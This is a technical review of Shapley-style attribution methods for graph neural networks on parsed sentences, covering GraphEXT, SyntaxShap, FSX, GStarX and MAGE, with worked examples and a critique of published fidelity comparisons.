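In economics, an externality is an effect on someone outside a transaction. *Explainable Graph Neural Networks via Structural Externalities* (Wu, Hao and Fan, 2025) applies the idea to graphs with a method called GraphEXT. GraphEXT divides all the words into groups, cuts every link between different groups, and lets a coalition's score depend on the whole division. The score of "good" could then depend on whether "not" and "bad" were in the same group.

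GraphEXT estimates a single score for each word. It draws a random order and a random division of the words into groups, then moves the words one at a time from their original groups into a growing coalition and averages the resulting changes in the coalition's score.

GraphEXT scores a coalition by running the network on each of its connected components and adding the outputs. The coalition is itself one of the groups, so none of its internal links are cut, however the other words are divided. For example, "good" alone gets the network's output for "good" whether "not" and "bad" are together or apart. Unless the released code differs from the published algorithm, the random divisions therefore have no effect, and GraphEXT estimates the Myerson value of the network's raw output. According to the paper, the method keeps efficiency, symmetry and the null player property, but this is true only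 for the rescored game.

Wu and colleagues justify the addition by saying that a network's outputs for separate components are independent. The node vectors are independent, since no message passes between components, but the prediction is not, because it comes from a readout such as average pooling, followed by a small neural network and class probabilities. With average pooling, two identical, unconnected phrases have the same average vector as one of them, so if one phrase gives a probability of 0.8, both together also give 0.8, whereas GraphEXT would add the two probabilities and get 1.6.

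In the three-word game with v as the probability minus 0.5, "good" has a probability of 0.9 and "not" has 0.5. GraphEXT would give the unconnected pair their sum, 1.4, whereas the network gives 0.2. The word scores are 0.617 for "good", 0.517 for "not" and −0.133 for "bad". "Not" scores this high partly because a neutral word on its own already has a probability of 0.5. Subtracting the blank-sentence output from each component would fix that problem but not the false assumption of independence.

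### SyntaxShap and the levels of the tree

A parse can also determine which marginal contributions to use at all. *SyntaxShap* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2024) explains how a language model chooses the next word of a sentence. The models it studies, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, are transformers, so every word can pass information directly to later ones and the parse isn't part of the computation. *SyntaxShap* uses the parse only to choose coalitions.

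The root of the dependency tree is level 1, its dependents are level 2, and so on. An allowed coalition contains every word down to some level and any selection of words from the next one. SyntaxShap scores a word by taking the equally weighted average of its marginal contributions to all allowed coalitions that go no deeper than the word's own level. For a ten-word sentence with one root and three further levels of three words each, scoring every word requires 109 marginal contributions, compared with 5,120 for computing all ten Shapley values.

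The direction of the links now matters. The path "good"–"bad"–"not" is the same undirected graph whichever word is the root, but the scores change.

| Root | "good" | "bad" | "not" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.067 | −0.067 |
| "bad" | 0.367 | −0.4 | 0.367 | 0.333 |

With "good" as the root, "not" can join the empty coalition, "good" alone, or "good" and "bad" together. Its contributions in these cases are 0, −0.7 and 0.5, which average −0.067. The calculation still uses the score for the unconnected pair, but that score now counts against "not" instead of "good". A syntax-based rule therefore doesn't necessarily remove the coalition that Zhang and colleagues objected to.

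Neither set of scores adds up to 0.5, because the rule gives equal weight to contributions that don't come from complete orders. Amara and colleagues attribute the loss of efficiency to the language model, because adding a word can lower its output. That can't be the cause, since adding "bad" lowers the score in this game too and the Shapley values still add up. If the rule used only orders in which higher levels join first, the scores would add up to 0.5. With "bad" as the root, there are two such orders, and they give "good" 0.35, "bad" −0.4 and "not" 0.55. Symmetry would still hold only between words on the same level, as it does in SyntaxShap, but the reader would know what total was being divided among the words.

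A weighted variant divides each score by the word's level, which assumes that words near the root matter more. This can underweight negation, since "not" usually depends on another word and often sits low in the tree.

The evidence for SyntaxShap is mixed. Amara and colleagues kept the top-scoring half of the words in each sentence and measured how far the probabilities of the ten most likely next tokens fell, so lower is better. On short sentences with and without negation, SyntaxShap scored 0.499 for Mistral 7B, against 0.684 for sampled Shapley values. For GPT-2, SyntaxShap did worse, scoring 0.273 against 0.251. The Mistral result is odd because random word scores also beat the sampled Shapley values, at 0.574. The sampling or the masking may have put the Shapley baseline at a disadvantage.

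Amara and colleagues also looked at 22 sentences in which Mistral 7B ignored a negation, such as continuing "A father is not a" with "father". They expected low scores for the negation words, but SyntaxShap ranked them first in more than 80% of cases. They conclude that the model reasons differently from people. A simpler explanation could also be that removing "not" may change the probability of "father" considerably, even though the model never respects the word's meaning. A high score shows that the model responds to a word but can't show what that response consists of.

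### Weighting coalitions by the messages they carry

Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) criticise GraphEXT for ignoring what happens inside the network. Their method, FSX, weakens each message in turn, at each layer, and records how much the prediction changes. A link gets a high weight if weakening its messages changes the prediction a lot. FSX then keeps the most sensitive part of the graph and multiplies each coalition's score by a factor that grows with the total weight of the links inside that coalition.

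An unconnected pair has no internal links, so its score shrinks towards zero instead of becoming a sum. If the factor for no links were 0.2, the −0.3 for "good" and "not" would become −0.06. But a single word has no internal links either, so the 0.4 for "good" would become 0.08. The rule therefore shrinks a strong word's own score along with the scores of the coalitions it is meant to discount. FSX also uses the factor as a weight when it averages marginal contributions, so its scores need not add up to the prediction or even to the rescored total.

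### What the reader has to take in

The designs ask for different amounts of work from the person reading the explanation.

| Design | Output for ten words | What it gives up | What the reader has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | 10 word scores, 45 pair scores | Context in the word scores | That pair scores absorb larger interactions |
| Myerson-Taylor | 10 word scores, 45 pair scores | Null player and symmetry for the network's own scores | The parse, and which words only connect |
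| MAGE | A few phrases | A full division of the prediction | The settings of τ, m and M |
| GraphEXT | 10 word scores | Null player and symmetry for the network's own scores | That unconnected outputs are added |
| SyntaxShap | 10 word scores | Efficiency, and symmetry between levels | The root and level of every word |

Pair scores also take more computation when it isn't feasible to compute a complete table. For 15-word reviews, Tsai and colleagues needed about 2,800 model runs to estimate Shapley-Taylor pair scores to a mean squared error of 0.001, and about 900 for Faith-Shap. Once a user has the complete table, every index in this section except FSX can be computed from it without running the model again, as long as the masked inputs are the same.

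The 15-node "good-natured" sentence has 105 pairs, too many to read. But only 14 of them include "good", and the Shapley value of "good" is exactly its own score plus half the sum of those 14 Shapley-Taylor scores. Sorting the 14 scores by size would show directly whether "good" lost credit through its pairing with "not", or with "natured", "bad" or "way".

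## Testing whether another value explains the model better

GraphSST2 doesn't record which words a network relied on, so researchers usually test an explanation by removing words and running the network again. Zhang and colleagues used this kind of test to argue that the HN value explains text better than the Shapley value. Later comparisons differ on which method does better on the same dataset, partly because they use different measures. The methods also differ in many ways besides the value they compute.

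### Four measures of an explanation

Let f(S) be the probability of the predicted class when only the words in S are present, and let N be the full sentence of n words. For an explanation S,

$$\text{fidelity}=f(N)-f(N\setminus S),\qquad \text{inverse fidelity}=f(N)-f(S),\qquad \text{sparsity}=1-\frac{|S|}{n}$$

A good explanation has high fidelity, meaning the model's predicted probability falls when its words are removed, and low inverse fidelity, meaning the probability barely falls when only its words are kept. Sparsity is the share of the sentence that the explanation leaves out. Longer explanations usually do better on both fidelity measures, so a fair comparison needs explanations of similar length.

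Zhang and colleagues combine the three into harmonic fidelity. They multiply fidelity by sparsity to get m₁, multiply inverse fidelity by the share of words kept to get m₂, and take a harmonic mean after rescaling:

$$H=\frac{(1+m_1)(1-m_2)}{2+m_1-m_2}$$

If the probability stays the same whether the user removes an explanation's words or keeps only those words, then m₁ and m₂ are both 0, and H is 1/2. Now suppose the network is certain of its prediction and the explanation contains 30% of the words. If removing them takes the probability from 1 to 0, and keeping only them leaves it at 1, H is still only 1.7/2.7, or about 0.63. Most of the useful range therefore lies between 0.5 and about 0.63, so small differences in H can matter more than they seem to.

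In the three-word game, adding 0.5 to v gives the probabilities, and one-word explanations score as follows.

| Explanation | Fidelity | Inverse fidelity | Harmonic fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.535 |
| "not" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.513 |
| "bad" | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.481 |

"Bad" ranks first by fidelity alone and last by inverse fidelity. Its fidelity is high because removing it leaves "good" and "not", the unconnected pair with the low score. Zhang and colleagues give that pair no weight when they score words, but their fidelity measure uses the network's output for whatever words remain, connected or not. Anyone who considers the output for unconnected words meaningless therefore has a reason to distrust the fidelity score too.

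The Shapley, Myerson and HN values all rank "good" first, "not" second and "bad" third. They would therefore produce the same explanation at any length and get identical scores on all four measures, even though "bad" is positive under the Shapley value and negative under the other two. The measures test which words a method selects, so they can miss large differences in the credit it assigns.

### Published comparisons on text

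Zhang and colleagues ran each method at eight sparsity levels from 0.5 to 0.85 and reported the method's best harmonic fidelity across those levels. The Twitter dataset is a second collection of sentence graphs, made from tweets with three sentiment classes.

| Dataset | GStarX (HN value) | SubgraphX | GraphSVX |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphSST2 | 0.5519 | 0.5487 | 0.5053 |
| Twitter | 0.5716 | 0.5494 | 0.4989 |

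The GraphSST2 gap between GStarX and SubgraphX is tiny, even on this narrow scale. If both had an inverse fidelity of 0 at a sparsity of 0.7, their scores would correspond to fidelities of 0.33 and 0.31. On Twitter, the same conversion gives 0.48 and 0.31, a larger gap. GraphSVX is close to the no-effect score on both datasets.

Because each score is the best of eight levels, the table may compare a long explanation from one method with a short one from another, which controlling for sparsity should prevent. The table also has no error bars. Zhang and colleagues repeated the GraphSST2 comparison on a graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour's message, and got a similar result, with scores of 0.5542 for GStarX, 0.5484 for SubgraphX and 0.5132 for GraphSVX. That run covered only 30 graphs because some methods needed more than 24 hours for the full set.

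The low GraphSVX scores are weak evidence against the Shapley value, because GraphSVX may not have computed it accurately. Heidari and Rabusseau compared GraphSVX with exact Shapley values on mutagenicity graphs of up to 20 nodes. The average cosine similarity was only 0.45, with a standard deviation of 0.66. They attribute this to poor convergence, so a larger sampling budget might have helped.

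The GStarX scores are not a clean test of the HN value either. Zhang and colleagues report the entropy of splitting credit evenly over each graph's nodes, which is the logarithm of the number of nodes. For GraphSST2 it averages 2.87, or about 18 words. The test sentences were therefore much longer than the dataset's overall average of 10.2 words, so GStarX probably scored most of them by averaging over fragments, which doesn't give the HN value of the full sentence.

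In *SAME*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2023) reran the comparison and found the opposite order on text, with SubgraphX ahead of GStarX. Their own method, also called SAME, scores connected phrases with a Shapley value limited to nearby words, then searches for a good combination of several phrases. When Bui and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison to evaluate MAGE, GStarX was ahead of SubgraphX again. All the results below are for GraphSST2 and a GCN.

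| Comparison | Measure | SubgraphX | GStarX | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Harmonic fidelity, best of eight levels | 0.5487 | 0.5519 | GStarX |
| Ye and colleagues | Fidelity, average of four levels | 0.262 | 0.183 | SAME, 0.373 |
| Bui and colleagues | Fidelity minus inverse fidelity, 30% of words | 0.225 | 0.273 | MAGE, 0.337 |

Each group's own method came first in its own comparison. The different measures may explain some of the disagreement, because the one Ye and colleagues report doesn't count how the chosen words perform alone. SAME, which still uses the Shapley value, also did far better than GStarX in Ye and colleagues' comparison, which suggests that how a method searches for words can matter more than how it divides credit. But in Bui and colleagues' set-up, SAME scored 0.216, below GStarX.

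The ranking of the methods also changes with the network being explained. Bui and colleagues compared them on GraphSST2. For a graph isomorphism network (GIN), which adds up the neighbours' vectors, SubgraphX scored higher than GStarX (0.307 to 0.264), and MAGE scored 0.309. For a graph attention network (GAT), GStarX scored higher than SubgraphX (0.250 to 0.192), and MAGE scored 0.266.

GraphEXT adds little to this comparison. *Explainable Graph Neural Networks via Structural Externalities* reports good results for it on both text datasets, but only against FlowX, GNNExplainer, GradCAM and PGExplainer. None of these divides the prediction with a Shapley or HN value over words, and the paper doesn't include SubgraphX or GStarX. GraphEXT also deletes absent words when it computes its scores, whereas the fidelity measure used to test it sets their features to zero and keeps their links.

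### Running times and queries

The methods differ greatly in how much computation they need. For one GraphSST2 sentence, Bui and colleagues counted the network runs, and Ye and colleagues measured the running time.

| Method | Runs of the network | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| SubgraphX | 255,000 | 36.5 |
| GStarX | 17,000 | 30.6 |
| SAME | 24,000 | 6.1 |
| MAGE | 2,000 | not measured |

GStarX needs fewer runs than SAME but takes five times as long, probably because it also multiplies large matrices. Timings vary a lot between papers. On molecules from the BBBP dataset, Zhang and colleagues measured 76 seconds for SubgraphX and 31 for GStarX, while Ye and colleagues measured 27 and 85. GraphSVX took only 3 seconds in Zhang and colleagues' test, but a fast estimate is of little use if it is inaccurate.

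Many sentences don't need any of these savings. A complete table for 14 words takes 16,384 runs, slightly fewer than the GStarX average. A table for 17 words takes 131,072 runs, about half the SubgraphX average.

### Graphs with known answers

Another kind of test uses graphs in which the experimenters know which nodes determine the label. In BA-2Motifs, each graph has 20 randomly connected nodes plus a five-node pattern, either a "house" or a ring, and the label depends on which pattern is present. Bui and colleagues report that GStarX did much worse than SubgraphX on this dataset, with an F1 of 0.180 compared with 0.620. GStarX did no better than choosing five of the 25 nodes at random, which would give an F1 of 0.2 on average.

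The sampling may explain this. GStarX samples 25 fragments of at most nine nodes from such a graph. If it draws them uniformly, a nine-node fragment contains the whole house or ring about once in 420 draws, so for most graphs none of the 25 would contain it. The result would then be evidence against the sampling, and how well the exact HN value does would still be unknown.

Bui and colleagues measured how well explanations matched the known chemical groups in Mutagenic, a set of molecules, using adjusted mutual information, which is about 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for a perfect match. GStarX scored −0.018, SubgraphX 0.595 and MAGE 1.000. The calculation treats each connected piece of an explanation as a separate group. An explanation that contains only the oxygen atoms of a nitro group would therefore lose points both for omitting the nitrogen and for splitting one group into two,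 even if the network relied on the oxygen alone.

Treating the planted pattern as the correct explanation assumes that the network uses it. On BA-2Motifs, Ye and colleagues measured a fidelity of 0.476 for GStarX and 0.493 for SubgraphX, so removing the nodes that GStarX chose changed the prediction almost as much as removing those that SubgraphX chose. If the same were true of the networks that Bui and colleagues trained, GStarX would be finding nodes that affect the prediction but aren't part of the planted pattern.

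### Changing only the index

The best published evidence is a test on planted patterns in which Bui and colleagues changed only MAGE's index. They also ran the test without requiring each group to be connected. BA-HouseGrid is like BA-2Motifs, but its planted patterns are a house and a three-by-three grid.

| Index | Connected groups required | F1 on BA-2Motifs | F1 on BA-HouseGrid |
|---|---|---|---|
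| Shapley-Taylor | No | 0.699 | 0.634 |
| Shapley-Taylor | Yes | 0.709 | 0.636 |
| Myerson-Taylor | No | 0.854 | 0.819 |
| Myerson-Taylor | Yes | 0.858 | 0.832 |

When groups must be connected, changing the index raises F1 by 0.149 on one dataset and 0.196 on the other. Requiring connected groups adds at most 0.013. The improvement therefore comes from the scores, which comparing whole methods could not have shown.

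Both datasets are synthetic, and their design suits the Myerson-Taylor index, which gives nodes credit for connecting others. In a planted house or grid, those connecting nodes are part of the correct answer, unlike the neutral "a" in "not a bad".

The advantage also shrinks when the indices score triples as well as pairs. On BA-2Motifs, F1 then rises to 0.92 for Shapley-Taylor and 0.96 for Myerson-Taylor. Shapley-Taylor with triples does better than Myerson-Taylor with pairs, so much of its original deficit came from using pair scores to represent a five-node effect. But scoring triples takes many runs of the network. Shapley-Taylor took 343,000, while Myerson-Taylor took 25,000 because it needs only connected coalitions.

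Bui and colleagues also compared the ordinary Shapley and Myerson values directly, but on image classifiers. They divided each of 50 photographs into 49 patches and linked adjacent patches. They then measured the difference between the summed scores of a group of patches and the group's actual effect on the output, where a smaller difference is better.

| Value | ResNet50, group kept | ResNet50, group removed | ViT, group kept | ViT, group removed |
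|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 0.083 | 0.123 | 0.058 | 0.065 |
| Myerson | 0.083 | 0.123 | 0.057 | 0.064 |

The two values are practically tied. The tie may not hold for sentences, because neither classifier is a graph network and a grid of patches is very different from a parse. But the test compares single-player scores, the kind at issue for "good", and its result does not support the idea that adding a graph to the rule generally makes the scores more accurate.

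In one experiment on GraphSST2, Bui and colleagues replaced MAGE's pair scores with Shapley values for edges, from a method called EdgeShaper. Fidelity minus inverse fidelity fell from 0.34 to 0.01. This large drop reflects a change of players from words to edges. The relevant comparison would have been MAGE with Shapley-Taylor scores for words, but their ablation of the two indices doesn't include text.

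### Unfamiliar inputs and a corrected measure

Like the scores for unconnected coalitions, fidelity can depend on the network's output for inputs unlike its training data. In *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023) give the example of a nitro group, which has only two bonds and is much smaller than any whole molecule in the dataset. High inverse fidelity for such a fragment might be due to the unusual input rather than a bad explanation.

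*GInX-Eval* (2023) found that explanations of a toxic molecule can lie closer to the network's representations of non-toxic molecules than to those of toxic ones. It also points out that deletion puts scattered explanations at a disadvantage, because the network can't pass messages between the pieces. On text, this should favour SubgraphX over GStarX when the network runs on the explanation alone, because SubgraphX's explanation is a single connected phrase, which resembles many of the GraphSST2 training examples. Removing that phrase may still leave the rest of the sentence in pieces.

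Zheng and colleagues use a stricter definition of a good explanation, under which the rest of the graph should add almost no information about the label once we know that the graph contains the explanation. Calculating this directly would require knowing how likely every possible graph is, so they propose a corrected fidelity measure that changes the input less drastically. Bui and colleagues used a version of this measure, described next.

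1. To test removal, delete each explanation word with probability 0.8 and keep the rest of the sentence.
2. To test the explanation alone, keep all its words and also keep each other word with probability 0.2.
3. Average the network's output over many random draws for each step, and subtract the removal average from the average for the explanation alone.

With probabilities of 1 and 0, this would equal fidelity minus inverse fidelity. The correction changed the GCN results on text.

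| Method | GraphSST2, original | GraphSST2, corrected | Twitter, original | Twitter, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SubgraphX | 0.225 | 0.141 | 0.320 | 0.238 |
| GradCAM | 0.253 | 0.169 | 0.363 | 0.268 |
| SAME | 0.216 | 0.141 | 0.397 | 0.293 |
| GStarX | 0.273 | 0.161 | 0.425 | 0.276 |
| MAGE | 0.337 | 0.200 | 0.471 | 0.317 |

MAGE stays first on both datasets, but GStarX loses second place to GradCAM on GraphSST2 and to SAME on Twitter. GStarX's lead over SubgraphX falls from 0.048 to 0.020 on GraphSST2 and from 0.105 to 0.038 on Twitter. Some of that drop is automatic, since milder changes to the sentence produce smaller differences, but the lead also falls in relative terms, from 21% to 14% on GraphSST2 and from 33% to 16% on Twitter.

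The correction is less convincing for short sentences than for large graphs. If an explanation has three words, all three still disappear in 51% of the draws, which leaves the same input that the original measure used. If the other seven words of a ten-word sentence each stay with probability 0.2, the draw adds an average of 1.4 words to the explanation, often without the words that would connect them to it. The result may look even less like a parsed sentence than the explanation alone does.

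### A controlled test from one table

A user can avoid most of these problems by using sentences short enough for a complete table. The test below changes only the value rule.

1. Choose one trained network and a set of sentences with at most 15 words, each with a negated sentiment word and another sentiment word elsewhere. Select them before calculating any scores, and include both positive and negative predictions.
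2. Fix the masking, the output and the zero point, and run the network on every coalition.
3. Compute the exact Shapley, Myerson and HN values from the resulting table.
4. Compare the rankings. Record where each rule places the second sentiment word, and set aside the sentences on which all the rules choose the same words, because deletion can't separate the rules there.
5. For the other sentences, take the top one, two and three words under each rule and look up the score without them and the score for them alone. The table also contains the best possible choice of each size and the average over all choices, which show how much room there was to improve.
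6. Report the results separately for connected and unconnected coalitions.

Step 6 matters because the rules disagree about exactly those coalitions. Take the version of the three-word game in which "good" and "not" together score −0.9. The Shapley value ranks "bad" first, while the Myerson and HN values rank "good" first. Deleting "bad" lowers the score by 1.4 and deleting "good" lowers it by only 0.3, which supports the Shapley ranking, but the 1.4 drop depends entirely on the score of the unconnected pair left behind, "good" and "not". Keeping only the top word supports the Myerson and HN rankings, because "good" alone scores 0.4 and "bad" alone scores −0.4, against 0.5 for the full set.

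The user can also check the size of the scores, which rankings don't reflect, by adding up the scores of each coalition's members and comparing the sum with the network's score for that coalition. In the original three-word game, with −0.3 for the pair, the average errors are as follows.

| Value | Five connected coalitions | "good" with "not" |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| Myerson | 0.17 | 0.93 |
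| HN | 0.17 | 0.95 |

The graph-based values fit the connected phrases better and the unconnected pair worse. An average over all the coalitions would hide this difference. A total of squared errors with KernelSHAP's weights would be even less useful, because the Shapley value minimises that total by construction for every sentence.

A last check uses only ordinary, complete sentences. It replaces the second sentiment word with a neutral word of the same type, such as "recent" for "good", parses the new sentence, and measures the change in the output. If "good" gets a low Shapley value but replacing it consistently causes a large change, that supports the claim of undercrediting without relying on unconnected coalitions. A small change is harder to interpret, because another positive word may be enough to keep the prediction positive.

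One striking sentence, like the original example, would not be enough to show which rule explains the model better. If two rules choose different words on 50 sentences, one of them would have to do better on at least 33 for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.
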